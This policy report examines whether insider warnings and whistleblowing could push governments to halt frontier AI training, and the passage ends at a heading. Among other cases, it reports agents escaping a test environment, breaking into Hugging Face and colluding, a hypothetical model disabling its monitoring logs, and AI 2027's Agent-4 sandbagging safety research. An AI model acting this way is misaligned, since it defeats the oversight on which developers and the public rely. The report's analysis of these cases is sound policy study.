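# Insider warnings and whistleblower disclosures as triggers for government intervention in AI

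## What insider alarm is, and what a government can do in response

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2024, some of their current and former employees have warned outsiders that the technology could do serious harm. These warnings are hard for outsiders to check because the companies hold most of the evidence. Whether a warning could still prompt a government to act depends on the type of warning and the type of action, which might even include halting the training of the most capable models.

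An *insider* is a current or former employee or contractor of an organisation who knows its work first-hand. *Insider alarm* is any warning of serious danger from an insider that reaches people outside the organisation. This is broader than whistleblowing, which a standard definition quoted in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) limits to "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under an employer's control. For example, an engineer who resigns and says that nobody in the industry knows how to control the next generation of models has raised an alarm without accusing anyone of a bad practice. A *disclosure* is the passing on of specific non-public information, as distinct from an opinion or a fear, and many alarms contain no disclosure.

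### Five forms of insider alarm

A public resignation mainly shows outsiders how strongly someone believes something. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company for life. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk and that OpenAI backed down only after press coverage. Few people would risk that much for a belief they don't hold, but taking the risk doesn't show that the belief is true. A resignation on its own also gives a regulator nothing to inspect.

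An open letter shows that more than one insider is worried. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024, and three prominent AI scientists from outside those companies endorsed it. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction and asked companies to stop punishing criticism. They included no unpublished test results and described no particular incident, probably because thirteen people had to agree on one text.

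A leaked document or recording gives outsiders something to compare with the official account. *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (Lochbaum 2018), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes an example from the Peach Bottom nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. In June 2007 a security guard told his managers that he had videotapes of colleagues asleep on duty, and they told him to stop filming. On 22 August inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, found that the guards were attentive. Nineteen days later a New York television station broadcast videos of sleeping guards, including one from 10 August. The videos undermined the inspectors' finding in a way that a statement of concern from the guard could not have. But a leak shows outsiders only what someone chose to copy, so the company can always reply that the rest looks different.

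Sworn testimony carries a penalty for lying and, in court, exposes the witness to hostile questioning. Erika Cheung, a former laboratory assistant at the blood-testing company Theranos, testified at the fraud trial of its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, that staff had deleted outlying results so that the technology would pass quality checks. According to The Irish Times' *Theranos whistleblower testifies she was alarmed by company’s blood tests*, Holmes's lawyers objected to the internal emails that prosecutors offered in support and stressed that Cheung had been an entry-level employee who hardly met Holmes. Testimony that withstands such questioning is stronger evidence than an interview, but it can come very late. Cheung left Theranos in 2014, and the trial took place after the company collapsed in 2018.

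Her more consequential act was a confidential report to a regulator. In 2015 she wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories, and her letter led to a surprise inspection. A report of this kind can carry the most detail, and it goes to people with the right to enter the building. But the public doesn't learn of it, so no one outside can complain if the agency fails to act. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the office that receives the report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. Its main recommendations include adequate staff and funding for the receiving office, as well as anonymity, legal protection, advice and financial rewards for whistleblowers.

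One person can use several of these forms. Cheung resigned, wrote to CMS, and then testified. The Peach Bottom guard reported to both his managers and the NRC.

### The response ladder

Official responses run from a politician's question to a shutdown. It helps to sort them into five rungs:

1. Attention: officials ask questions in public but use no legal power. Members of Congress wrote to Theranos to ask what it was doing for patients who had received inaccurate results, as RAPS, a professional body for regulatory affairs, reported.
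2. Inquiry: an authority gathers evidence. In April 2007 the NRC wrote to Peach Bottom's owner to ask whether its guards were inattentive.
3. Voluntary commitments: the company promises to change, and no law holds it to the promise. Peach Bottom's owner answered a month later that the guards were fine and that it was adding radio checks anyway.
4. Binding rules: the state writes new obligations into law or into a licence. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the fraud at the energy company Enron.
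5. An order to stop: the state forbids the activity. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom's one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours, because operators were sleeping in the control room.

Governments don't have to climb the rungs in order. In the 1987 case the regulator went from first information to the top rung in a week, and wrote limits on working hours into the plant's licences only two years later. In 2007, after a similar complaint about the same plant, it stayed near the bottom, sending a letter, investigating and issuing a mild formal finding, with no fine or shutdown. Lochbaum sees no good reason for the difference, but the regulator may have seen the sleeping reactor operators of 1987 and the sleeping guards of 2007 as quite different dangers, even if the management failure was the same. The 1987 order described continued operation as "an immediate threat to the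 public health and safety", while the later investigation concluded that the public had been adequately protected throughout.

### Why stopping training differs from blocking a release

For AI, the top rung could mean an order not to release a model or an order not to train it. *Frontier training* is the training of models at or beyond the capability of the best existing ones. Over months, computers adjust the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines its behaviour. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the training time of leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It estimated that runs much longer than nine months make no economic sense, a limit the trend would reach around 2027. The final run is the last step of a longer process of experiments, which includes models the company never releases, according to Denain and Wu's *Final training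 runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). A period of internal use follows. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, at least six weeks passed between internal availability and announcement, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

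Blocking a release is fairly easy for a regulator, because there is a finished product and a launch date, and the company has to request approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a "release gate" at which officials review safety tests and then authorise the model or demand more work, though its scheme also allows for tests during training. Stopping a training run is harder, because there is no launch to wait for and no customer who might complain, and the people who know what is happening are mostly the company's staff.

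Some dangers also arise before a model is released. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the evaluation group METR in January 2025, lists three that a test just before release does little or nothing to address: thieves may steal the weights, employees may secretly misuse the model, and AI agents may pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. Something close to the third happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. No customer was involved. METR also points out that withdrawing a model from public service ends the risk from outside users, but stopping training leaves behind weights that someone can still steal. An order to stop a training run is therefore much more useful in the run's second month than the day after it finishes.

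### Triggers, accelerants and pretexts

A *trigger* is an event without which a government would not have taken a given action when it did. A government may act after an insider alarm without acting because of it, so the test is whether it would have taken the same action at the same time if the disclosure had not happened and everything else had stayed the same. Philosophers have long analysed causes this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* credits David Lewis with the best-known version, from 1973.

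Taken literally, the definition is too broad, because it includes any disclosure that changed when the government acted. We therefore also need to ask whether the action was already on its way. If it was, and the disclosure only brought it forward, the disclosure was an *accelerant*. A *pretext* doesn't meet even the literal definition, because the government had already decided to act and the disclosure only gave it a respectable reason. Without the disclosure, another reason would have served about as well.

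In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a company called Corvane sends internal test results to a safety agency on 3 March. They show that a model halfway through training has learned to switch off the logs that staff use to monitor it. On 20 March the agency orders Corvane to stop the training run, which would otherwise have finished on 30 June. We can then ask what would have happened without the engineer's message.

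- Suppose the agency had no inspectors at Corvane and no other source. The run would have gone on to the end of June, so the message was a trigger.
- Suppose inspectors were due on 10 April with a list of checks that included the logs. The order would have come in the middle of April. The message was an accelerant, worth about four weeks.
- Suppose a minister had drafted the order in January, after a quarrel with Corvane over a contract, and was waiting for an occasion. Any bad headline in March would have done. The message was a pretext.

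The answer changes if the training run in the second version finishes on 5 April. The inspectors then arrive after the model is complete, and the four weeks determine whether they can stop the run. With training runs, a warning that speeds up an intervention can therefore matter as much as one that triggers it.

The test is known to fail when another disclosure would have prompted the same action. If a second engineer had been ready to post the same results on 4 March in case the first backed out, the order would have come at about the same time without the first message. The test therefore implies that the first message did nothing, although the agency plainly acted on it. Philosophers call this preemption, and Lewis later proposed a radical revision of his theory because of it. For this report, it is enough to change the test so that it removes all the disclosures together. Theranos is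 a case where this is needed, because while Cheung wrote to the regulator, her colleague Tyler Shultz was giving details to *The Wall Street Journal*. *Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes Banned From Operating a Lab* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reported that in July 2016 CMS revoked the company's approval to operate and banned Holmes from running a laboratory for at least two years. It is more useful to ask whether CMS would have done this if both former employees had stayed silent than to ask which of them caused it.

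The 1987 shutdown of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant comes close to a clear case of a disclosure triggering government intervention. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), operators had been sleeping or inattentive on shift for at least five months. The Commission received information about this on 24 March and ordered the plant closed on 31 March, and it is hard to see what else explains the date. The notice doesn't identify the informant, and the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* mentions only "a tip", so the case is better evidence about disclosures than about insiders. The tip also may not have been the whole cause, since the order cited the company's enforcement history, which had already given the regulator reasons to distrust the plant.

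The same test can apply to events other than disclosures. In August 2026 Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, pressed for a September markup (the session at which a committee amends a bill) of the FRONTIER Act, a major AI bill already before Congress. He also wanted to add language on containing AI models, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). His reason was the Hugging Face incident. The incident was at most an accelerant for the bill as a whole, but it could fairly be called the trigger for the containment language if Congress adopts it.

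### Why whistleblower law fits AI badly

All of this assumes that insiders speak, which depends partly on the law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people who report misconduct, illegal activity, fraud or other wrongdoing. A *protected disclosure* is one that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) justify these protections on the grounds that employees often see wrongdoing well before the public or the government does, but fear of retaliation keeps them quiet. They expect this to be especially true in AI, where the people who built a model may be the only ones able to recognise its risks.

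US whistleblower law may not protect an AI company's employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. The general federal act covers government employees, and it protects them when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, whether or not anyone broke a law. Protections for private-sector workers mostly apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of legal violations, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. Frontier developers are private companies, and few laws restrict what they may train. The signatories' central legal complaint in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* was that many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated", so there was no violation to report.

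Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose own safety test finds that its new model, with a little effort to get round its safeguards, can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to keep up with competitors, the company adds protections that its staff think are easy to beat, and publicly misdescribes the test results. After a disaster, a creative prosecutor might find a charge that sticks, but beforehand it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. The legal position of an employee who reports the results in confidence and loses her job for it is also highly uncertain. An employee would have even less misconduct to report if her company told the truth and broke no rule, but continued a training run that she thought was reckless.

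A nuclear worker is in a much stronger legal position. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, US law prohibits employers in the industry from discriminating against employees for reporting safety concerns. The worker can also report a breach of licence terms, such as an operator sleeping on shift.

The obvious fix is to give AI workers the "substantial and specific danger" standard that federal employees already have, and bills that would do so were pending in Congress in August 2026. People who favour stronger protection disagree about how much it would help. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that an employee may be unable to prove that a danger is substantial and specific, because experts differ widely on AI risk and nobody can say in advance when a danger will arrive or what form it will take. It points to a proposal that would instead protect anyone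 who reasonably believes that speaking up makes a catastrophe less likely. Sayidali and colleagues are less worried because courts have not read the existing phrase as requiring a catastrophe. Bullock and Arnold expect the standard to exclude "highly speculative future harms", and expect that the main Senate bill would not cover disclosures to the media.

These positions are probably closer than they look, because they concern different kinds of alarm. An employee who gives an agency a bad test result for a named model has specific evidence to show, while one who fears where the whole field will be in three years does not, even if the fear is well founded. Under such a law, the confidential report would be the safest of the five forms, and a resignation statement or an open letter to the press would gain little protection.

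Contracts can silence employees even where the law might protect them. After the row over its exit terms in 2024, OpenAI promised not to enforce them. This was a voluntary commitment, the third rung of the ladder, and it did not change the law that had allowed the terms, as Bullock and Arnold note. Any other frontier developer could write similar ones. A court might well refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but an employee deciding whether to speak still has to consider the risk of being sued, even if she would win.

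## Four views of what insider alarm can achieve

An insider who speaks up despite these risks may not change what a government does. Some people expect a good disclosure to be enough, while others think only a disaster will move officials. Sceptics say governments shouldn't act on insiders' fears at all. Others want a permanent regulator that doesn't depend on anyone raising the alarm. The first two views are mostly predictions about governments and the other two are mostly advice to them, so one person can consistently hold more than one.

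### Disclosure can be enough

People who put their hopes in disclosure assume that officials lack facts that company staff have, that staff who speak out are believable because they give up a lot to do so, and that officials will act once they learn the facts.

The premise about missing facts is the best supported. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that companies held unpublished information about how well their safeguards worked, and had only weak duties to share it with governments. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at frontier developers, describes insiders as the "first (and possibly only) signals" of catastrophic developments. Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball disagreed about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, but they argued together in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI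 Development* (2024) that the public can't deliberate about AI policy if it has no idea what companies are building.

Companies have since given them more reason to worry. Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, report that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. They also report that OpenAI then kept quiet about another incident for weeks, until outside investigators found it. This is good evidence that companies withhold information, but weaker evidence that insiders will disclose it, since a victim and outside investigators revealed these incidents.

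The argument that insiders are credible depends on what they risk or lose by speaking out. According to AIWI, Kokotajlo risked equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed. Officials can reasonably assume that such people mean what they say. But AIWI also found 16 cases in about a year in which insiders went to journalists anonymously. An anonymous source risks less, at least until the company identifies her, so officials have to judge her claims by her documents.

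The weakest premise is that informed officials will act. AIWI's best examples come from outside frontier training. It credits Frances Haugen, who released internal Facebook documents, with shaping the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, and it links the Tesla reports to a recall of 2 million vehicles. After an internal Meta document allowing the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors became public in August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation.

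Governments do respond to disclosures, sometimes with binding rules. But none of these responses stopped anyone from training a model, and helping to shape a law is a weaker effect than triggering one. AIWI also picked its 22 cases from more than 70, and alarms that achieved nothing are probably less likely to be publicly recorded. AIWI says the direct link between Kokotajlo's own case and policy is unknown.

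### The leaked memo in *AI 2027*

The most detailed account of how a disclosure might move a government is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and others published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, an American company called OpenBrain racing a Chinese rival called DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain relies on 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 to do its research. An older model that monitors Agent-4 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some safety research, which suggests that it has been doing that research badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. Researchers circulate a memo, and the safety team asks management to shelve the model. Management hesitates because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

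In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to *The New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of government officials and company managers. The committee hears the case for and against stopping all use of Agent-4, then votes. The scenario then splits into two endings that follow from the same leak and the same evidence.

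In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs go away, and its leaders persuade themselves they have dealt with the risk. The President later turns down a Chinese offer of a pause treaty because America is winning. By the end of 2027, humans have probably lost their last chance to control their own future. This ending assumes the government has enough authority to stop the model but can't tell a real fix from a cosmetic one, and that it fears China more than it fears the AI.

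In the "slowdown" ending, public pressure and their own fears lead the members to vote 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the links between the copies of Agent-4, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches the copies contradicting one another and shuts the model down. The President then uses the Defense Production Act to close the competing projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. This ending assumes much more of the state, because officials have to listen to voters, find expertise outside the company and reorganise an industry within weeks. OpenBrain still continues frontier training, building new models that its staff can understand better.

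The leak therefore matters less than its place in the plot suggests. It puts the government on a committee, but whether the committee stops Agent-4 depends on two people changing their votes. The committee may have been coming anyway, because the White House was already nervous about the speed of progress. If so, the leak sped up the intervention rather than triggering it. The race ending was written first, as the one that seemed most plausible, and AI 2027 says that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

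Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so a former insider's fears can reach the top of a government, but attention is the lowest rung of the ladder. In July 2026 Kokotajlo, Larsen and four co-authors were still trying to persuade governments and companies to slow down, now with a proposal to delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) until 2040. The industry has also changed since they wrote the original scenario. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind, so a committee inside one company would leave the other two free to carry on.

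### Only a disaster will move a state

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who endorsed the 2024 letter, told NDTV that the head of one AI company had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it "would get governments to regulate". In Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell adds that the executive expects governments not to step in without such a disaster. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who also endorsed the letter, warned in November 2026 that an AI catastrophe of this kind was only a matter of time. Neither scientist is recommending a disaster, and it is possible to support a right to warn while doubting that warnings will be enough.

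This doubt is mostly about incentives. Acting on a warning means definitely losing some growth and angering companies now to avoid a harm that officials can't see and that may never come. Visible harm removes much of the uncertainty and makes it damaging for officials to do nothing. They then have to act quickly, and tend to use proposals that already exist. On this view, earlier warnings are useful because they give people a reason to write those proposals in advance.

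The Hugging Face incident fits the pattern on a small scale. Within days, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026), lawmakers had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would let federal officials shut models down. Six House members from both parties also proposed compulsory security audits for the most powerful models. These were bills, not laws, and the harm was a computer break-in, far less serious than Chernobyl. A much smaller event may be enough to get a government started, or it may lead only to proposals.

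Governments may also respond to evidence that is stronger than a warning but short of a disaster. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that evidence of an acute risk of catastrophe could trigger a halt. It also asks whether researchers could set up controlled scenarios that serve as convincing "warning shots", a term that usually means limited disasters that alert people to larger ones. If a laboratory demonstration could persuade officials, they could act before anyone was hurt.

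Even a real disaster might not slow the companies down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence as a choice between leading and following. In a simplified version, the leader wins a prize *V*, while the follower gets *S*, which is close to zero. With probability *p*, the AI causes a catastrophe and both suffer a loss *D*, whoever built it. Leading is worth *V* − *pD* and following is worth *S* − *pD*. The difference is *V* − *S*, which does not depend on *D*, so a disaster that convinces everyone that *D* is larger than they had thought does not change the incentive to lead.

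It can even speed up the race. Suppose a company puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% if it leads and 10% if its rival does. Leading is now better than following by *V* − *S* + 0.05*D*, so the worse a catastrophe looks, the more the company wants to lead. According to the paper, a warning shot works only if it is severe enough to prompt measures that change the payoffs, such as liability for harm.

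This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes a scare will make companies cautious, but less so for those who expect a disaster to make governments act, because a government can change the incentives for every company under its authority. No one has that authority over two rival governments, though, so the model applies to them too.

Waiting is also risky. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as hardware spreads, algorithms improve and companies release dangerous models. He adds that it may be impossible to tell when the point of no return has come. Those who think governments will act only after a disaster may be right, but by then an order to stop may no longer work.

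### Insider fears are no ground for intervention

In September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said the worries were "made up". The US President and Chinese authorities dismissed them as fearmongering, according to Martindale's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (2026). The best argument for this view doesn't assume that anyone invented the worries.

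This view distinguishes facts from forecasts because an insider may know exactly what a model did last week without having special knowledge of what models will do in 2030. When Ball and Kokotajlo wrote in TIME in 2024, some forecasters expected AI to matter about as much over the next decade as word processing had, while others expected it to become something like a new and smarter species. Two years of rapid progress have made the low end of that range hard to defend, but they haven't settled whether the technology will be catastrophic.

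Insiders with the same evidence can also interpret it differently. In *AI 2027*, the less worried researchers answer that probes often give false alarms, and that close monitoring would contain even a hostile model. A government that acts on the most frightened employee's warning overrules colleagues who saw the same data. This objection is weaker when colleagues share the alarm. After a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the industry, key staff still there publicly endorsed the concern that companies may be racing towards catastrophe, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

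Sceptics also distrust the motives behind alarm, because talk of world-ending power makes a product sound impressive and a large company can afford to comply with strict rules more easily than a small rival. Martindale notes that leading Western developers favoured outside governance, while supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download, were far less keen. In *AI 2027*, companies that have fallen behind OpenBrain lobby for rules to slow it down.

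Individual insiders also have interests. Bullock and Arnold, who support whistleblower protection, accept that an overly broad law could let disgruntled staff pass trade secrets to competitors. Three of the six named whistleblowers in AIWI's study later founded AI accountability organisations, so raising the alarm can lead to a career. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a test result false, and it is hard to see what Kokotajlo stood to gain by risking most of his family's wealth.

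The argument about China matters most, because it would hold even if the insiders were right. If an American halt would just let China take the lead, a government could believe a warning completely and still refuse to act. The race model gives this some support, since in it each side would rather lead than follow, however bad the shared danger is. But the argument assumes that China would continue while the United States stopped. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government is the side that wants a mutual slowdown, because it is behind.

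These points make a good case against ordering a company to stop on the strength of one person's fear, but not for leaving officials uninformed. Ball and Kokotajlo began from the same uncertainty and worried that a misinformed public might either pass "clueless laws" or do nothing when a response was needed. They proposed that developers tell the public whenever they first observe a major new capability in a model, under either a legal duty or a voluntary commitment.

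### A standing regulator should replace the alarm

Some supporters of strict oversight agree with the sceptics that one person's statement should not be able to stop an industry. They consider alarm an unreliable signal because an insider can be wrong, and silence may only mean that staff are afraid or that nobody looked. A regulator that receives routine reports from every developer could check a worrying claim against other evidence before acting on it. It could also act when no one has complained.

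Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, takes the Hugging Face incident as his main example. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated it, but only because OpenAI agreed, and OpenAI set the timetable and scope. In *The people building the most powerful AI*, Carson (2026) wants the law to guarantee auditors continuing access, alongside government examiners. He also wants developers to report serious incidents during internal training and testing, and to preserve the logs. In *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Chen (2026) reports that a former safety lead at OpenAI went further in October 2026, calling for regulation like that of nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy" in how companies release models.

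*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) sets out how reporting might work. Before releasing a model, a company writes a "national security case" with claims about the model's safety. Any event that later weakens one of those claims counts as an incident, and the company must notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency contains the incident and then develops defences against future ones. An employee wouldn't have to decide alone whether a worry was serious enough to risk her career, because the company would already have settled what it had to report. But the cases are due before public deployment, so the scheme as described could miss a model that misbehaves halfway through training.

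Other proposals would draw on more sources than insiders. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues argue that developers should report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society, so that all three can see new risks sooner. *Radical Optionality* recommends building up the state's capacity as soon as possible without creating significant barriers to innovation. Its recommendations include powers to gather information and protection for employees who report risks to the appropriate government office, so insiders would be one source among several.

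Many supporters of whistleblowers would accept that role. The signatories of the 2024 letter agreed that insiders should begin with a confidential process once an adequate one exists, and wanted the freedom to go public until then. *Call on AI Companies*, the text of an AIWI campaign, cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, showing that three-quarters of the people who won SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to raise their concerns internally. Insiders are still needed when a regulator is strong. Bullock and Arnold point out that the SEC has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012, in an industry it already regulates closely.

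The obvious weakness is that the regulator doesn't exist yet. Bullock and Arnold observed in 2025 that the United States mostly did not require audits or incident reports, and they thought this was unlikely to change soon. Congress would have to create the system, and may not do so without an alarm or a disaster.

Auditors also need staff who will talk to them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to Turner, Scorah and Koch. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers dispute. Whoever is right, the researchers' former colleagues now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an auditor.

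### The questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions, most of which evidence can at least partly answer.

1. What do insiders know that governments don't? Hopes for disclosure depend on staff having decisive facts, and they may have fewer than outsiders imagine. OpenAI failed to monitor the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even after catching them colluding, according to Turner, Scorah and Koch. Staff can't disclose what their company never looked for.

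2. What proof persuades officials? Sceptics are on firm ground when an insider offers only a fear, and on much weaker ground when she brings a test result. Documents may not settle the matter either. The fictional committee in *AI 2027* had the full case in front of it and still split 6–4.

3. Does harm have to come first? If so, a great deal depends on its size and timing. It would have to be bad enough to move a government, and early enough that the government could still do something.

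4. Which channel works best? A leak can reach voters and dozens of state attorneys general at once, while a confidential report can give a regulator details that no newspaper could safely print.

5. How does politics filter the warning? Officials hear an alarm through their existing views on China, on the companies and on the other party. In *AI 2027* the legislators keenest to stop AI come mostly from the opposition, which has less to lose by believing the leak.

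6. Does the state have the power to act? Lawmakers who propose a kill switch presumably think that existing law doesn't clearly provide one. Legal power might not be enough, either, if Barnett is right that the spread of hardware and better algorithms could put AI development beyond a government's practical reach.

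## The AI warnings of 2024 and 2025

Most of the best-known insider warnings of 2024 and 2025 were about OpenAI. They led to apologies, new contracts, letters from members of Congress and a Senate hearing, but no government restricted frontier training because of them. This is only weak evidence against the view that disclosure can be enough, because the insiders' best documents were about how OpenAI treated departing staff. The insiders mostly had only their own judgement to offer on how dangerous its models would become.

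### The departures of May 2024

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike announced almost simultaneously in mid-May 2024 that they were leaving (Fortune, 2024). They had led the Superalignment team, which was trying to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had disbanded the team by the end of that week. It said it was moving the work into its other research teams, a change it had begun weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

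Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Five people familiar with the team's work supported his account, according to another Fortune (2024) report. They said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board fired chief executive Sam Altman and took him back within days. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman, so his own departure may have had as much to do with that fight as with any new danger.

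The shortage of computing power was a real disclosure, but it concerned a budget and gave officials no particular model to worry about. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had "a lot more to do". Late in May, OpenAI said it was forming a safety and security committee and had begun training a new flagship model, according to a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald. The committee was a voluntary commitment, the third rung of the ladder, and a company starting a major training run might have set one up anyway.

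More people left over the summer, and by August nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on long-term risks were gone, according to Kokotajlo's count in Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*. Resigning to raise an alarm leaves fewer people at the company who could report the next problem.

### The exit contracts

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported one reason why few of the people who left OpenAI had explained their departures. OpenAI gave departing staff a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that also barred them from acknowledging it existed, according to her report as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

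Kokotajlo refused when he resigned that April, and estimated that he was risking roughly $1.7 million in equity. (Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had a much larger audience, left two months before his equity would have vested.) Refusing left Kokotajlo free to criticise OpenAI, but confidentiality agreements still barred him from revealing its secrets. This probably helps explain why so much of what he and his colleagues said publicly was opinion.

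Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the equity threat. According to Gizmodo, Vox then published leaked documents which suggested that he had, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat. The next day, 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released most former staff from it, keeping it only where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

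Of the disclosures in these two years, this one came closest to being a trigger, although the response came from a company, not a government. OpenAI reversed its policy within about a week of the first Vox report. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the company had been working to fix the problem as quickly as possible, which leaves open when that work began. Staff anger may have mattered as much as the bad press, since OpenAI depends on researchers whom its competitors would gladly hire.

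The contracts also gave insiders a legal complaint that they didn't have about AI risk itself. On 1 July 2024 a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the SEC, and The Washington Post obtained the letter from a congressional source. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a release from the whistleblowers' law firm, lists four alleged violations:

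- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements confidential, although the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- Staff had to give up the financial awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

In their letter, the whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement and to fine the company for each improper one. They also asked it to make OpenAI tell all past and current employees about the violations and their right to report to the SEC. These measures would have freed more people to talk but would not have stopped any training runs. Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, said that the complaint was "not about halting or destroying the development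 of AI".

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, took up the complaint within days. His staff asked OpenAI for records on 19 July, and on 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many employees had asked permission to give information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. This was attention, the lowest rung, because he requested answers but did not compel them. The complaint probably triggered the letter, but Grassley had already campaigned against such agreements for more than a decade.

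Grassley's letter also describes a Washington Post report in which employees said OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date. However, his three questions were about paperwork rather than the tests. He may have asked about the subject he knew best.

### The Right to Warn letter

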